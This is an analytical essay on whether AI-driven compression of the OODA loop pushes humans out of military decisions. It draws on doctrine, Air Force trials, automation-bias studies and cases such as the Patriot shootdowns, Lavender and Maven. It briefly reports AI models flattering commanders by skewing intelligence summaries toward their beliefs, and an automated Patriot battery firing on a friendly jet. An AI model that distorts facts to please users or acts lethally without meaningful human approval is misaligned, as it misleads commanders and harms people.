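# The OODA loop compression argument: whether AI speed pushes humans out of decisions in war

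## What is the OODA loop, and how did it become an argument about AI?

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people and organisations make decisions in a conflict. John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a colonel in the United States Air Force, developed it in the 1970s. Officers use the model to explain why a force that adapts quickly can beat one with more or better weapons, and it has since spread to business, litigation and policing.

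Artificial intelligence software can run through parts of the OODA loop in seconds or less. Since the mid-2010s, military writers in the United States and China have predicted that if one side uses such software, its rivals must do the same or lose, and commanders will hand decisions to machines because people take too long. Fights between such forces could then escalate before anyone stopped them. Loop compression means shortening the loop until people can no longer take part in time.

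### Boyd's loop

Boyd started from air combat. He had flown the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War, and he wanted to explain its success against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which could climb faster and fly higher. He credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave the pilot a wider view, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch from one manoeuvre to another with less effort and delay.

Suppose a Sabre pilot with a MiG behind him breaks hard to the left. The MiG pilot sees the turn (he observes). He works out what it means from the speed and position of both aircraft and what he has learned about such fights (he orients). He chooses to cut inside the turn (he decides) and moves the stick (he acts). This takes a second or two, and by then the Sabre has rolled back to the right. The MiG pilot is now following a turn that the Sabre has abandoned, and he has to start again from a worse angle. If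 the Sabre changes direction again before he finishes, his second correction will fit the situation even less well than his first.

Boyd called this getting "inside" the opponent's loop, by acting so that the opponent's picture of events is always out of date. The effect builds over several rounds, because each wrong response leaves the slower pilot with more to correct. An article in the online Small Wars Journal explains that in everyday military speech the phrase just means going through the cycle faster than the enemy, but argues that speed is not the point of Boyd's model. For Boyd, the quality of a decision depended on what the opponent was deciding at the same time, so a pilot who reverses his turn quickly but predictably gains very little.

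Boyd didn't draw the full loop until 1995, in a few slides titled *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, and the drawing doesn't look much like a circle. Observation, on the left, takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the effects of one's own actions. It feeds orientation, where Boyd placed cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. Then come decision, which he also labelled "hypothesis", and action, which he also labelled "test". Feedback runs from decision and action back to observation. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", lead straight from orientation to action and from orientation back to observation.

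Much of Boyd's theory depends on those two arrows. Orientation guides what a pilot looks for, and it lets an experienced pilot act without a separate decision step. On this account, speed comes largely from already understanding the situation well. A force that understands it poorly will only make its mistakes sooner if it shortens its cycle. Johnson (2022) uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to argue against plans to automate the loop.

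Military practice has usually been simpler than the diagram. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, describe the traditional American view as one in which advantage goes to whoever observes, orients, decides and acts "more skillfully and rapidly" than the adversary. Speed is much easier to measure than skill, which makes it tempting to reduce the loop to its speed and merge it with the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Most claims about AI and the OODA loop are about kill chains, which, unlike Boyd's loop, have a beginning, an end and a length in minutes.

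Military software projects were using the idea of the loop well before the present wave of AI. In the mid-2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme named Deep Green to help commanders generate courses of action, compare them and predict their effects. Its aim was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle" (quoted in Kania, 2017, *Battlefield Singularity*), but commanders would still have made the decisions.

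### In, on and out of the loop

The debate also involves a second loop, unrelated to Boyd's. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a control system waits for a person's input, and the loop they mean is the machine's control circuit. Chinese military writers call Boyd's loop 循环 or 环 (cycle, ring) and the control loop, which may or may not include a person, 回路 (circuit). English uses "loop" for both, which makes it easy to infer that "people are leaving the loop" because "the loop is getting shorter", an inference that may be justified but needs an argument.

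In military usage, a person is usually said to be in the loop if they must approve each engagement, on the loop if they can only supervise the weapon and stop it, and out of the loop if they can do neither once the weapon is active. The closest official definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its glossary sorts weapons by what the operator does and doesn't use the loop terms, but its categories match them fairly well.

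| Place of the person | Category in the directive | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Selects the individual targets or specific target groups that the weapon engages |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | Watches a weapon that selects and engages targets itself, and can intervene to stop it |
| Out of the loop | Any other autonomous weapon system | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets without further intervention |

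Under these definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon can be highly automated. Software may find, track, identify and rank the targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot. A missile that homes in on its target after launch can also qualify as semi-autonomous. The operator only has to choose the target, which must be an individual target or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general type of tank. A person can therefore be in the loop while making only one choice near the end of a long automated process.

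An operator-supervised weapon must also let its operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Their ability to do so depends on how fast the engagement runs. A crew might be able to supervise a ship's defences against two incoming missiles but not against forty. The category, however, depends on how engineers designed the weapon, so a system could keep its official label in a battle too fast for its operators to supervise.

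The directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems, which recommend targets or plans while a person makes the formal decision. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that such software changes the commander's position but not their authority. Algorithms increasingly determine what information is visible, which targets come first and which courses of action look feasible in the time available. Human agency, in Watson's words, "is not displaced, but it is conditioned". In Boyd's terms, the software has become part of orientation, which shapes every other part of the loop.

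### Hyperwar

The best-known American version of the argument dates from 2017, when John R. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. The word "hyperwar" already had other meanings. According to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, Allen and Husain used it for fighting in which people make hardly any of the decisions in the OODA loop, so each cycle becomes nearly instantaneous. An extract under their names in the magazine FORCE adds a second feature, the ability to carry out many actions at once.

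Their article opens with a fictional attack on an American guided-missile destroyer. An unnoticed cyberattack blinds the ship's sensors and locks its defensive systems. Swarming autonomous weapons then arrive in waves, reacting to the ship and to each other. The sailors unlock some of the defences but cannot respond fast enough, and the fight is over in minutes. In Boyd's terms, the crew's picture of events is out of date before the first weapon hits.

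Husain was more careful in an interview with the defence technology outlet C4ISRNET the same year. He described hyperwar as the use of AI "to shrink the OODA cycle to nothingness", which would leave hardly any room for people in the loop "in most places". He suggested that an old fighter aircraft without a cockpit, flown by good software, might overcome its usual disadvantage against a newer one with a pilot, since it would be free of the physical limits of a human body. But commanders would still supply the intent, and people would still decide whether to start a war. A human might also be needed to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He warned that too little human control too soon would compromise safety and transparency, while too much would leave a force vulnerable to "tight enemy OODA loops".

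That is a claim about where in a war people can still usefully decide, and it is easier to defend than the slogan. Later versions made some claims weaker and others stronger. Allen and Husain spoke to a Pentagon programme in December 2021. In the summary by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, the time for a loop still fell to near zero, but Allen now defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advanced technologies, which hardly anyone would dispute. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), a forecast of conflicts after 2030, claims that AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the most decisive early engagements. It also claims that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop or even on it "will lose", which leaves out Husain's balance between two dangers.

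### Intelligentized warfare and the "battlefield singularity"

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) reached similar ideas at about the same time, partly by reading American ones. Its theorists say that modern warfare moved from a mechanized stage to an "informatized" one built on computer networks, and they expect AI to bring the next stage, "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争). Kania, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, traced the early debate through Chinese-language sources. She found that PLA researchers had closely followed the Pentagon's plans for AI and had analysed Deep Green in several articles. DeepMind's AlphaGo particularly caught their attention when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and PLA institutions then held high-level seminars on what the match meant for command in war.

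This discussion produced the idea of a "battlefield singularity" (奇点), the point at which human thinking can no longer keep pace with machine-driven combat. In her report, Kania credited the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", and elsewhere she has attributed it to Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college in Nanjing. Past the singularity, machines would do most of the fighting. Commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", meaning they would no longer take part in each combat decision but would keep ultimate authority.

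Kania doubted that the PLA had a settled view, and she thought its habits could lead it either way. Senior officers tend to centralise authority and distrust subordinates, so a machine that lets them bypass those subordinates might appeal to them. But they might be just as reluctant to delegate to a machine, especially in an army that answers to the Communist Party. She thought an imminent move to full autonomy unlikely. She also wrote that the PLA might prove less averse than the US military to taking people out of the loop, which better supports the argument that America must hurry.

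In January 2019, as The Washington Times (2019) reported, Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University wrote in the army's official newspaper about a shift towards high-speed, extremely destructive operations. On 18 May 2021, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu wrote in PLA Daily (2021) that war was gradually entering the "seckill" era. "Seckill" is a common rendering of 秒杀, literally "kill in a second", which Chinese gamers use for an instant defeat and online shops for a flash sale. The phrase "seckill era" may well be older than their article. By their account, the OODA cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, they wrote, drones that could both find and strike a target brought it close to real time.

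The series is memorable but proves little, because the three officers gave no source for the figures and did not explain what they had timed. The last entry describes a kill chain, in which a drone finds and hits a target, but an army's understanding of a war does not update as quickly as its drones can strike. The officers were writing about the dangers of intelligentized operations, and they ended by warning that a war fought largely between unmanned systems would carry incalculable risks that people could not easily control.

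The word 秒杀 seems to be missing from a more recent PLA article, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in PLA Daily on 21 January 2025. The article is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Its English translation has no equivalent of the word. The closest expression is "surprise strike", which the translator gives as 突袭 in Chinese, an ordinary military term for a sudden attack. Both authors work at the National Defense University, and Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They recognise that AI is a weaker deterrent if commanders refuse to let it fire weapons, but that allowing it to fire means machines decide who lives and dies. They conclude that AI "must remain subject to human control".

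Many Chinese authors agree with them. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers assumed joint decision-making by officers and machines would become the norm. In a 2020 PLA Daily article on future infantry, Li Jiyong argued that the leading role of people becomes more prominent as technology advances. These writings are evidence against the view that the Chinese military is eager to hand over command, although practice can drift the other way despite such doctrine, and the army's political leadership controls PLA Daily.

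Chinese writers broadly agree that AI makes the loop faster. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey by an American research organisation, reports that they expect it to speed up every step from intelligence collection to decision. Some also concluded that AI would favour whoever struck first. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (roughly, "The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), agree that AI speeds up the "Boyd cycle" but reject that conclusion. They think AI strengthens great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves nuclear stability unchanged. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 has added urgency on the Chinese side. Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reports that a PLA Daily commentary after the campaign said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point" and its adoption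 was inevitable.

### The argument in four premises

A short Chinese article, *管控好智能化风险* ("Controlling the Risks of Intelligentization"), states nearly the whole argument. Xu and Yang (2020) write that militaries know AI is unreliable but keep pursuing it because no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither raced. As a result, they argue, human supervision may weaken greatly or disappear, from tactics up to strategy. By speeding up one side's decisions, AI also gives the opponent less time to react and makes striking first more tempting.

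On this account, machines could end up in charge even if nobody wants that. In his writing on military AI, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, has similarly argued that commanders may much prefer to keep people in control but still remove them, because they fear being slower than an enemy who has done so. The fear is reasonable if small advantages decide battles. Scharre (2015), in *Future of Warfare*, told the US Senate that they often do, since even a slightly longer-range sensor or a longer spear can determine who survives. He was speaking of military capability in general, and the argument about AI depends on the separate question of whether faster decisions give a similar advantage.

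The argument needs each of its steps, and a critic can accept some and deny others, as Jia and Wang do when they grant the faster loop and deny the threat to nuclear stability. Set out in order, it has four premises:

1. **AI shortens the loop.** Software reduces the time that a force needs to observe, orient, decide and act, and does so in real operations against an enemy who is trying to interfere.
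2. **The faster side gains so much that rivals must follow.** Speed has to outweigh accuracy, numbers, geography and supply often enough that a slower military cannot afford to stay slow.
3. **Human judgment becomes the slow step, and militaries remove it or reduce it to a formality.** The formality matters as much as the removal: a person who approves every strike without time to assess any of them is in the loop in name only.
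4. **Fights at that speed escalate before anyone can stop them.** Scharre's name for this is "flash war", in which automated systems on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can intervene.

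## Does AI speed up military decisions, and does the faster side win?

AI greatly speeds up some parts of the OODA loop, in some cases cutting them from minutes to seconds. How much this shortens the whole loop depends on how long deciding took before. A shorter loop forces rivals to shorten theirs only if they have no better response.

### What the Pentagon is trying to shorten

When the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so engineers trained image-recognition software to mark vehicles, buildings and people in the footage. In Boyd's terms, this shortens observation and a small part of orientation. Maven has since grown into a much broader targeting system, which American forces used in the 2026 war against Iran.

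JADC2 (Joint All-Domain Command and Control) is a plan to reduce the delays between steps by linking the sensors and weapons of all the American services. If an Air Force drone spots a missile launcher that only an Army battery can reach, for example, someone has to move the coordinates from one service's network to the other's. Progress has been slow. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes was still asking in 2025 how to get from "however many disparate systems are out there today" to a manageable number.

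DARPA's idea of mosaic warfare dates from about the same time as Maven. A modern fighter carries its own radar, jammer and missiles, and an air force that loses the aircraft loses all of them. In a mosaic force, many cheaper, mostly uncrewed craft would carry those parts, and commanders would combine them afresh for each task. Software would suggest the combinations, since a staff could not compare thousands of them in time. This would make it faster to assemble a force. DARPA also hoped a mosaic force would lengthen the enemy's loop, because the enemy would struggle to tell which pieces mattered. That aim is closer to Boyd's thinking than anything in Maven or JADC2.

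### The Air Force trials

The most useful public measurements come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. In the second experiment, held in the summer of 2025, crews had to match a target with a suitable aircraft and weapon. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand and wrote software to help them. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it.

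Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that the software generated ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He partly blamed the two-week schedule, and he expected that a person would have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. The official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), gives a similar time but reports 30 times as many options, with accuracy on a par with the human crews. Claude's numbers imply about three times as many, so the two figures probably measure different things.

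In the third trial, American, Canadian and British operators had the harder task of drawing up whole battle plans, for instance for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft to other bases. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, as saying that the software produced plans in under a minute and was "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods. Of the best system's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met the same standard.

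These large differences are strong evidence that software can now draft this kind of plan far faster than a crew. The claim about quality is weaker because it compares the best of several systems with typical human performance, and Henley doesn't say how many plans the judges scored or what counted as valid. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Claude's example of a bad plan in the previous trial was about cloud, so the 97% is poor evidence that the developers had fixed that problem. The account also doesn't mention anyone jamming the network or feeding the software false reports, as a real enemy would.

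The measured times also end when the plan appears, so they leave out any checking. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part in the third trial, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but in need of work. Suppose an officer needs 90 seconds to check one plan. Checking all ten plans from the second trial would take her 15 minutes, which is nearly as long as the software saved. If she takes the first plan that passes, her time depends on how reliable the software is. When 97% of plans are good, she will usually check just one and finish in about two and a half minutes, including a minute for the software. When only half are good, she will check two on average and take four minutes, compared with one minute if she doesn't check at all.

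### How much time is there to save?

Speeding up a decision shortens only that step of the kill chain. In a hypothetical strike on a missile launcher, 20 minutes pass from first sighting to impact. Analysts spend four minutes identifying the launcher, and commanders spend five deciding what to do. An aircraft then flies for eight minutes to get within range, and its weapon takes three more to reach the target. If software cuts the decision from five minutes to one second, the strike still takes 15 minutes and one second, so the whole chain is only 1.33 times faster.

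Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If deciding takes up a fraction *d* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d*/*s*) times faster. Here *d* is a quarter and *s* is 300. Raising *s* further would make almost no difference, because even an instant decision would leave the other three quarters of the time unchanged. If software also cut identification from four minutes to ten seconds, the chain would fall to just over 11 minutes, about 1.8 times faster than the original. The rest is flying time, which a faster decision can't shorten, though commanders might reduce it by using good forecasts to choose where to station the aircraft beforehand.

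If a ship's radar picks up a supersonic missile 29 kilometres away, closing at a kilometre a second, the crew has 29 seconds before impact. If they take 20 seconds to decide, the remaining nine are too few for an interceptor that needs 12 seconds to launch and reach the missile. Software that decides in one second leaves 28 seconds, which is enough for two attempts.

Faster decisions matter most where deciding is the slowest step, as in missile defence, electronic jamming and defence against cyberattacks. They matter much less where physical movement takes most of the time. A tank brigade that needs two days to reach the front gains very little from a plan that arrives 18 minutes sooner.

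For an air force with plenty of weapons, AI may increase the number of strikes more than it speeds up each one. An officer who spends five minutes on each target can approve 12 in an hour. If software makes the same choice in a second, the force can strike as many targets as its aircraft and munitions allow, even though each strike still takes a quarter of an hour.

### Does the faster side win?

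Saving five minutes on the strike in the example helps only against launchers that stay in one place for between 15 and 20 minutes. Both forces would hit launchers that stay longer and miss those that leave sooner. The enemy can therefore move its launchers every 12 minutes or put out decoys, either of which may be cheaper than building a faster kill chain of its own. The second premise is that rivals must follow the faster side, but they can often make its speed less useful instead. The ship has fewer alternatives, though its captain could still stay out of the missile's range.

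Recent wars offer little evidence that speed wins wars either. If the timings that three Chinese officers gave in PLA Daily are roughly right, the United States was far faster than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Taliban's government collapsed within about two months in 2001, but the Taliban were back in power 20 years later. Someone who thinks the faster side wins could reply that planners worry about the opening campaign, and that the first weeks of a war over Taiwan might settle the outcome. That seems reasonable, but it limits the claim to certain wars, and people would have to argue for it case by case.

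Boyd's own evidence is weaker than his reputation suggests. During the Korean War, the US Air Force claimed to have shot down roughly ten MiGs for every Sabre lost, but later researchers have put the ratio much lower, especially against Soviet pilots. Training and the Sabre's radar gunsight also help explain its record, so it is hard to know how much was due to faster transitions between manoeuvres. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) cites James Hasík's 2013 critique of Boyd's work and legacy when introducing the loop. It still calls the loop a useful way to separate the parts of a decision, but notes that in any real organisation the steps run in parallel, with complicated feedback between them.

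It is hard to say which side has the faster loop, because a pilot's loop takes seconds, an air headquarters plans its missions over days, and a government may need months to change its aims. A force can speed up its pilots' loops without speeding up the others. Anyone can also look back at a victory and say that the winner got inside the loser's loop. Unless someone measures the loops before the fight, the claim that the faster side wins can't be proved wrong, so it is of little use to a commander.

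Another objection is that Boyd's model is sound but its users have misread it. Johnson criticised plans to automate the loop because speed is worth little without sound orientation, and language models add a new way for orientation to go wrong. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that PLA Daily called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. Suppose a commander already believes that the enemy will attack in the north. A sycophantic model that summarises a thousand intelligence reports for him will give most space to the ones that agree. He orients quickly but becomes more confident in a view he never tested.

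The best reply is that software could improve orientation while speeding it up, as the Air Force says it did in Las Vegas. It could also give people more time to think. Dennis Williams, a Canadian captain who took part in the third trial, expected AI to free up time for "the human aspects of warfare". A headquarters that gets its plan 18 minutes sooner can spend those minutes questioning it. But if both premises are right, commanders will have less time to think even though the software saves them some, because the enemy might use the same 18 minutes to strike.

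### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have made the most developed case that AI will not push people aside. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the other parts of a decision, such as judgment. In an earlier essay, they compared this to people buying more butter when bread gets cheaper.

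Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the data at hand, such as recognising a tank in a photograph or estimating where it will be in an hour. Prediction needs data, and it also needs judgment, which they define as specifying how much each possible outcome is worth. In their version of the OODA loop, data belong to observing, prediction to orienting and judgment to deciding. This doesn't match Boyd's version perfectly, because he included culture and experience in orientation, and those surely shape what a commander values.

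Better prediction doesn't replace judgment. Suppose software estimates that a truck is a disguised missile launcher with probability *p*. Destroying a launcher does good *B*, and destroying a civilian truck does harm *C*. On average, a strike does more good than harm only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If hitting a civilian truck is nine times as bad as hitting a launcher is good, *p* must be above 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, *p* must be above 99%. A better model estimates *p* more accurately, but someone still has to choose *B* and *C*, and the right values may change overnight, for instance when a ceasefire is close.

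When commanders can fix those values beforehand, one act of judgment can cover thousands of cases and the machine can do the rest. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to pull decisions towards the top of an organisation. When the values depend on local detail, each prediction needs a fresh judgment from somebody close to the scene, and decisions spread downwards to junior soldiers. The essay sorts military tasks by how clear the goals are and how good the data are:

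| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Goldfarb and Lindsay think most of war falls outside the top left box, and that an intelligent enemy will try to keep it there. In the truck example, the enemy can lower *p* by making launchers look like delivery vans or by poisoning the software's training data. It can also raise *C* by parking the launchers beside a school. On a larger scale, it can spread disinformation and try to split an alliance over what its forces should be allowed to hit. They therefore expect that wars with AI could be longer and less decisive, nearly the opposite of hyperwar, though they admit that faster and more volatile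 wars are also possible.

### Does their argument still hold?

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before today's language models, about systems that classified and forecast. They gave planning as one example of work that people and machines would share. People and machines did share the planning in the third Air Force trial, but the software drafted complete plans that accounted for risk, fuel and timing, so the machine's part has grown.

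Software can also learn some of what they called judgment. It can predict what a commander would want from past orders and a general instruction in plain language, so nobody has to write out *B* and *C* for every kind of truck. This makes it possible to settle many more decisions beforehand, and it weakens their claim that easier prediction keeps creating work for people.

Other parts of the argument have held up better. Predicting what a commander would want is different from having the authority to decide or being responsible for the result. Chinese military writers make the same distinction. A 2025 article quoted in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Armies therefore still depend on the quality of their commanders. Goldfarb and Lindsay asked in 2020 whether China's military had the operational experience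 to make AI work in wartime. In January 2026 China's defence ministry put two generals under investigation. According to War on the Rocks, they were the last top Chinese military leaders with much operational experience.

Their point about data also holds, since no model can infer the location of a launcher that no sensor has detected. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but not to prevent strategic surprise, partly because the data needed to avoid one are often missing, corrupted or inaccessible under classification rules. A more capable model might detect some deceptions that fooled an older one, but Brenner also expects adversaries to use AI for spoofing, so it is unclear which side gains.

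Goldfarb and Lindsay allow that machines may replace people in some purely tactical decisions, where the problem is well defined and data are plentiful. A ship under missile attack is close to that case. Almost nothing except a missile skims the sea at a kilometre a second, and everyone on board agrees that it should be stopped. A soldier who sees a man on a roof with a radio also faces a tactical problem, and may have just as little time. But the man could be a spotter for enemy artillery or somebody trying to reach his family, and software that decides in a second has no better evidence than the soldier about which he is.

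Even on the ship, the captain still makes a judgment when switching the defences to automatic, perhaps hours before any missile appears. The captain assumes that nothing else in the area will look like a missile. An enemy who knows this can send slower missiles along an airliner's route.

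## Are people losing control of decisions as the pace rises?

Some weapons already fire without waiting for a person, mostly in air and missile defence. Where a person still approves each strike, it is harder to tell whether the approval has become a formality, because the records look the same either way. Approval works as a check only if the person could have found out that the machine was wrong and could have refused. The third premise also requires that militaries are giving up human judgment specifically because the enemy's speed leaves no time for it.

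### The Patriot shootdowns

American Patriot batteries, which fire at aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. In one case the crew approved a mistaken engagement, and in the other nobody seems to have meant to fire.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. It didn't answer a Patriot battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot's software compared the aircraft's flight path with stored profiles and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's equipment for talking to headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily ask anyone with a fuller picture of the sky. They believed the missile was heading for them, and they had about a minute to decide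 whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad because it covered types from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

Commanders then told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic missile track appeared on a battery's screens on 2 April, and a command post ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as the launchers were ready, hitting a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

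The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, more than the nine real missiles.

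The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little time to decide, as the third premise would predict. But a working link to headquarters or narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile would probably have saved the aircraft without giving the crew more time.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students monitor several gauges in a simulated flying task. Half also had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right but the computer might not be. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the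 gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, the students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes a larger test with a military theme, on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those who knew least tended slightly to distrust the AI.

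Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

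The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice rounds against 52%. With only two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which strengthens the case that training or selection helped.

The opposite error, rejecting good advice, looks far more common in their results, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. It would be a mistake to take those figures at face value, though.

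If 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures and got AI advice on four in nine of them, there would be about 524 trials with advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was correct and matched the advice had no reason to change it, but would apparently be counted as having rejected correct advice.

People can still die when a crew distrusts an automated system. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

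None of these experiments tested people with a rising number of decisions per hour, so they can't show that a faster pace makes automation bias worse. The machine's reliability may matter as much as pace. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If 97% of plans are sound, as with the best software in the Air Force trials, only about one in 33 will be bad, and an officer may stop checking them carefully.

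### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegation that human approval has become a formality comes from Gaza, where the Israeli army used two systems to recommend targets. Gospel recommended buildings, and Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham described both in +972 Magazine, Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024. His report on Gospel quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, as saying that the system had produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army used to produce 50 a year in Gaza.

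Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

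The army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people kept control of the general rule, which would fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's expectation that automation moves judgment towards the top of an organisation. But this wouldn't show that anyone properly checked the individual cases.

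Even if the officers' account is right, the enemy's speed doesn't explain the 20 seconds. Twenty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in about 39 days. The army tracked many of the targets to their homes, and these people were not about to attack. Abraham's sources described pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

### Maven and the school in Minab

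The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. Before the war, an Army corps with 20 people using Maven had roughly matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

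A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each could have received more attention than that, because many people can review targets at once and planners can start years ahead. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US Central Command, as saying that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

On the first day, one strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 182 dead. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described a preliminary American inquiry that found the United States responsible.

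*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the strike to human error, though early commentary blamed AI. It cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list compiled over decades. Analysts had missed public information about the school, as well as new walls visible from space. Software that compared old and new images might have caught the change.

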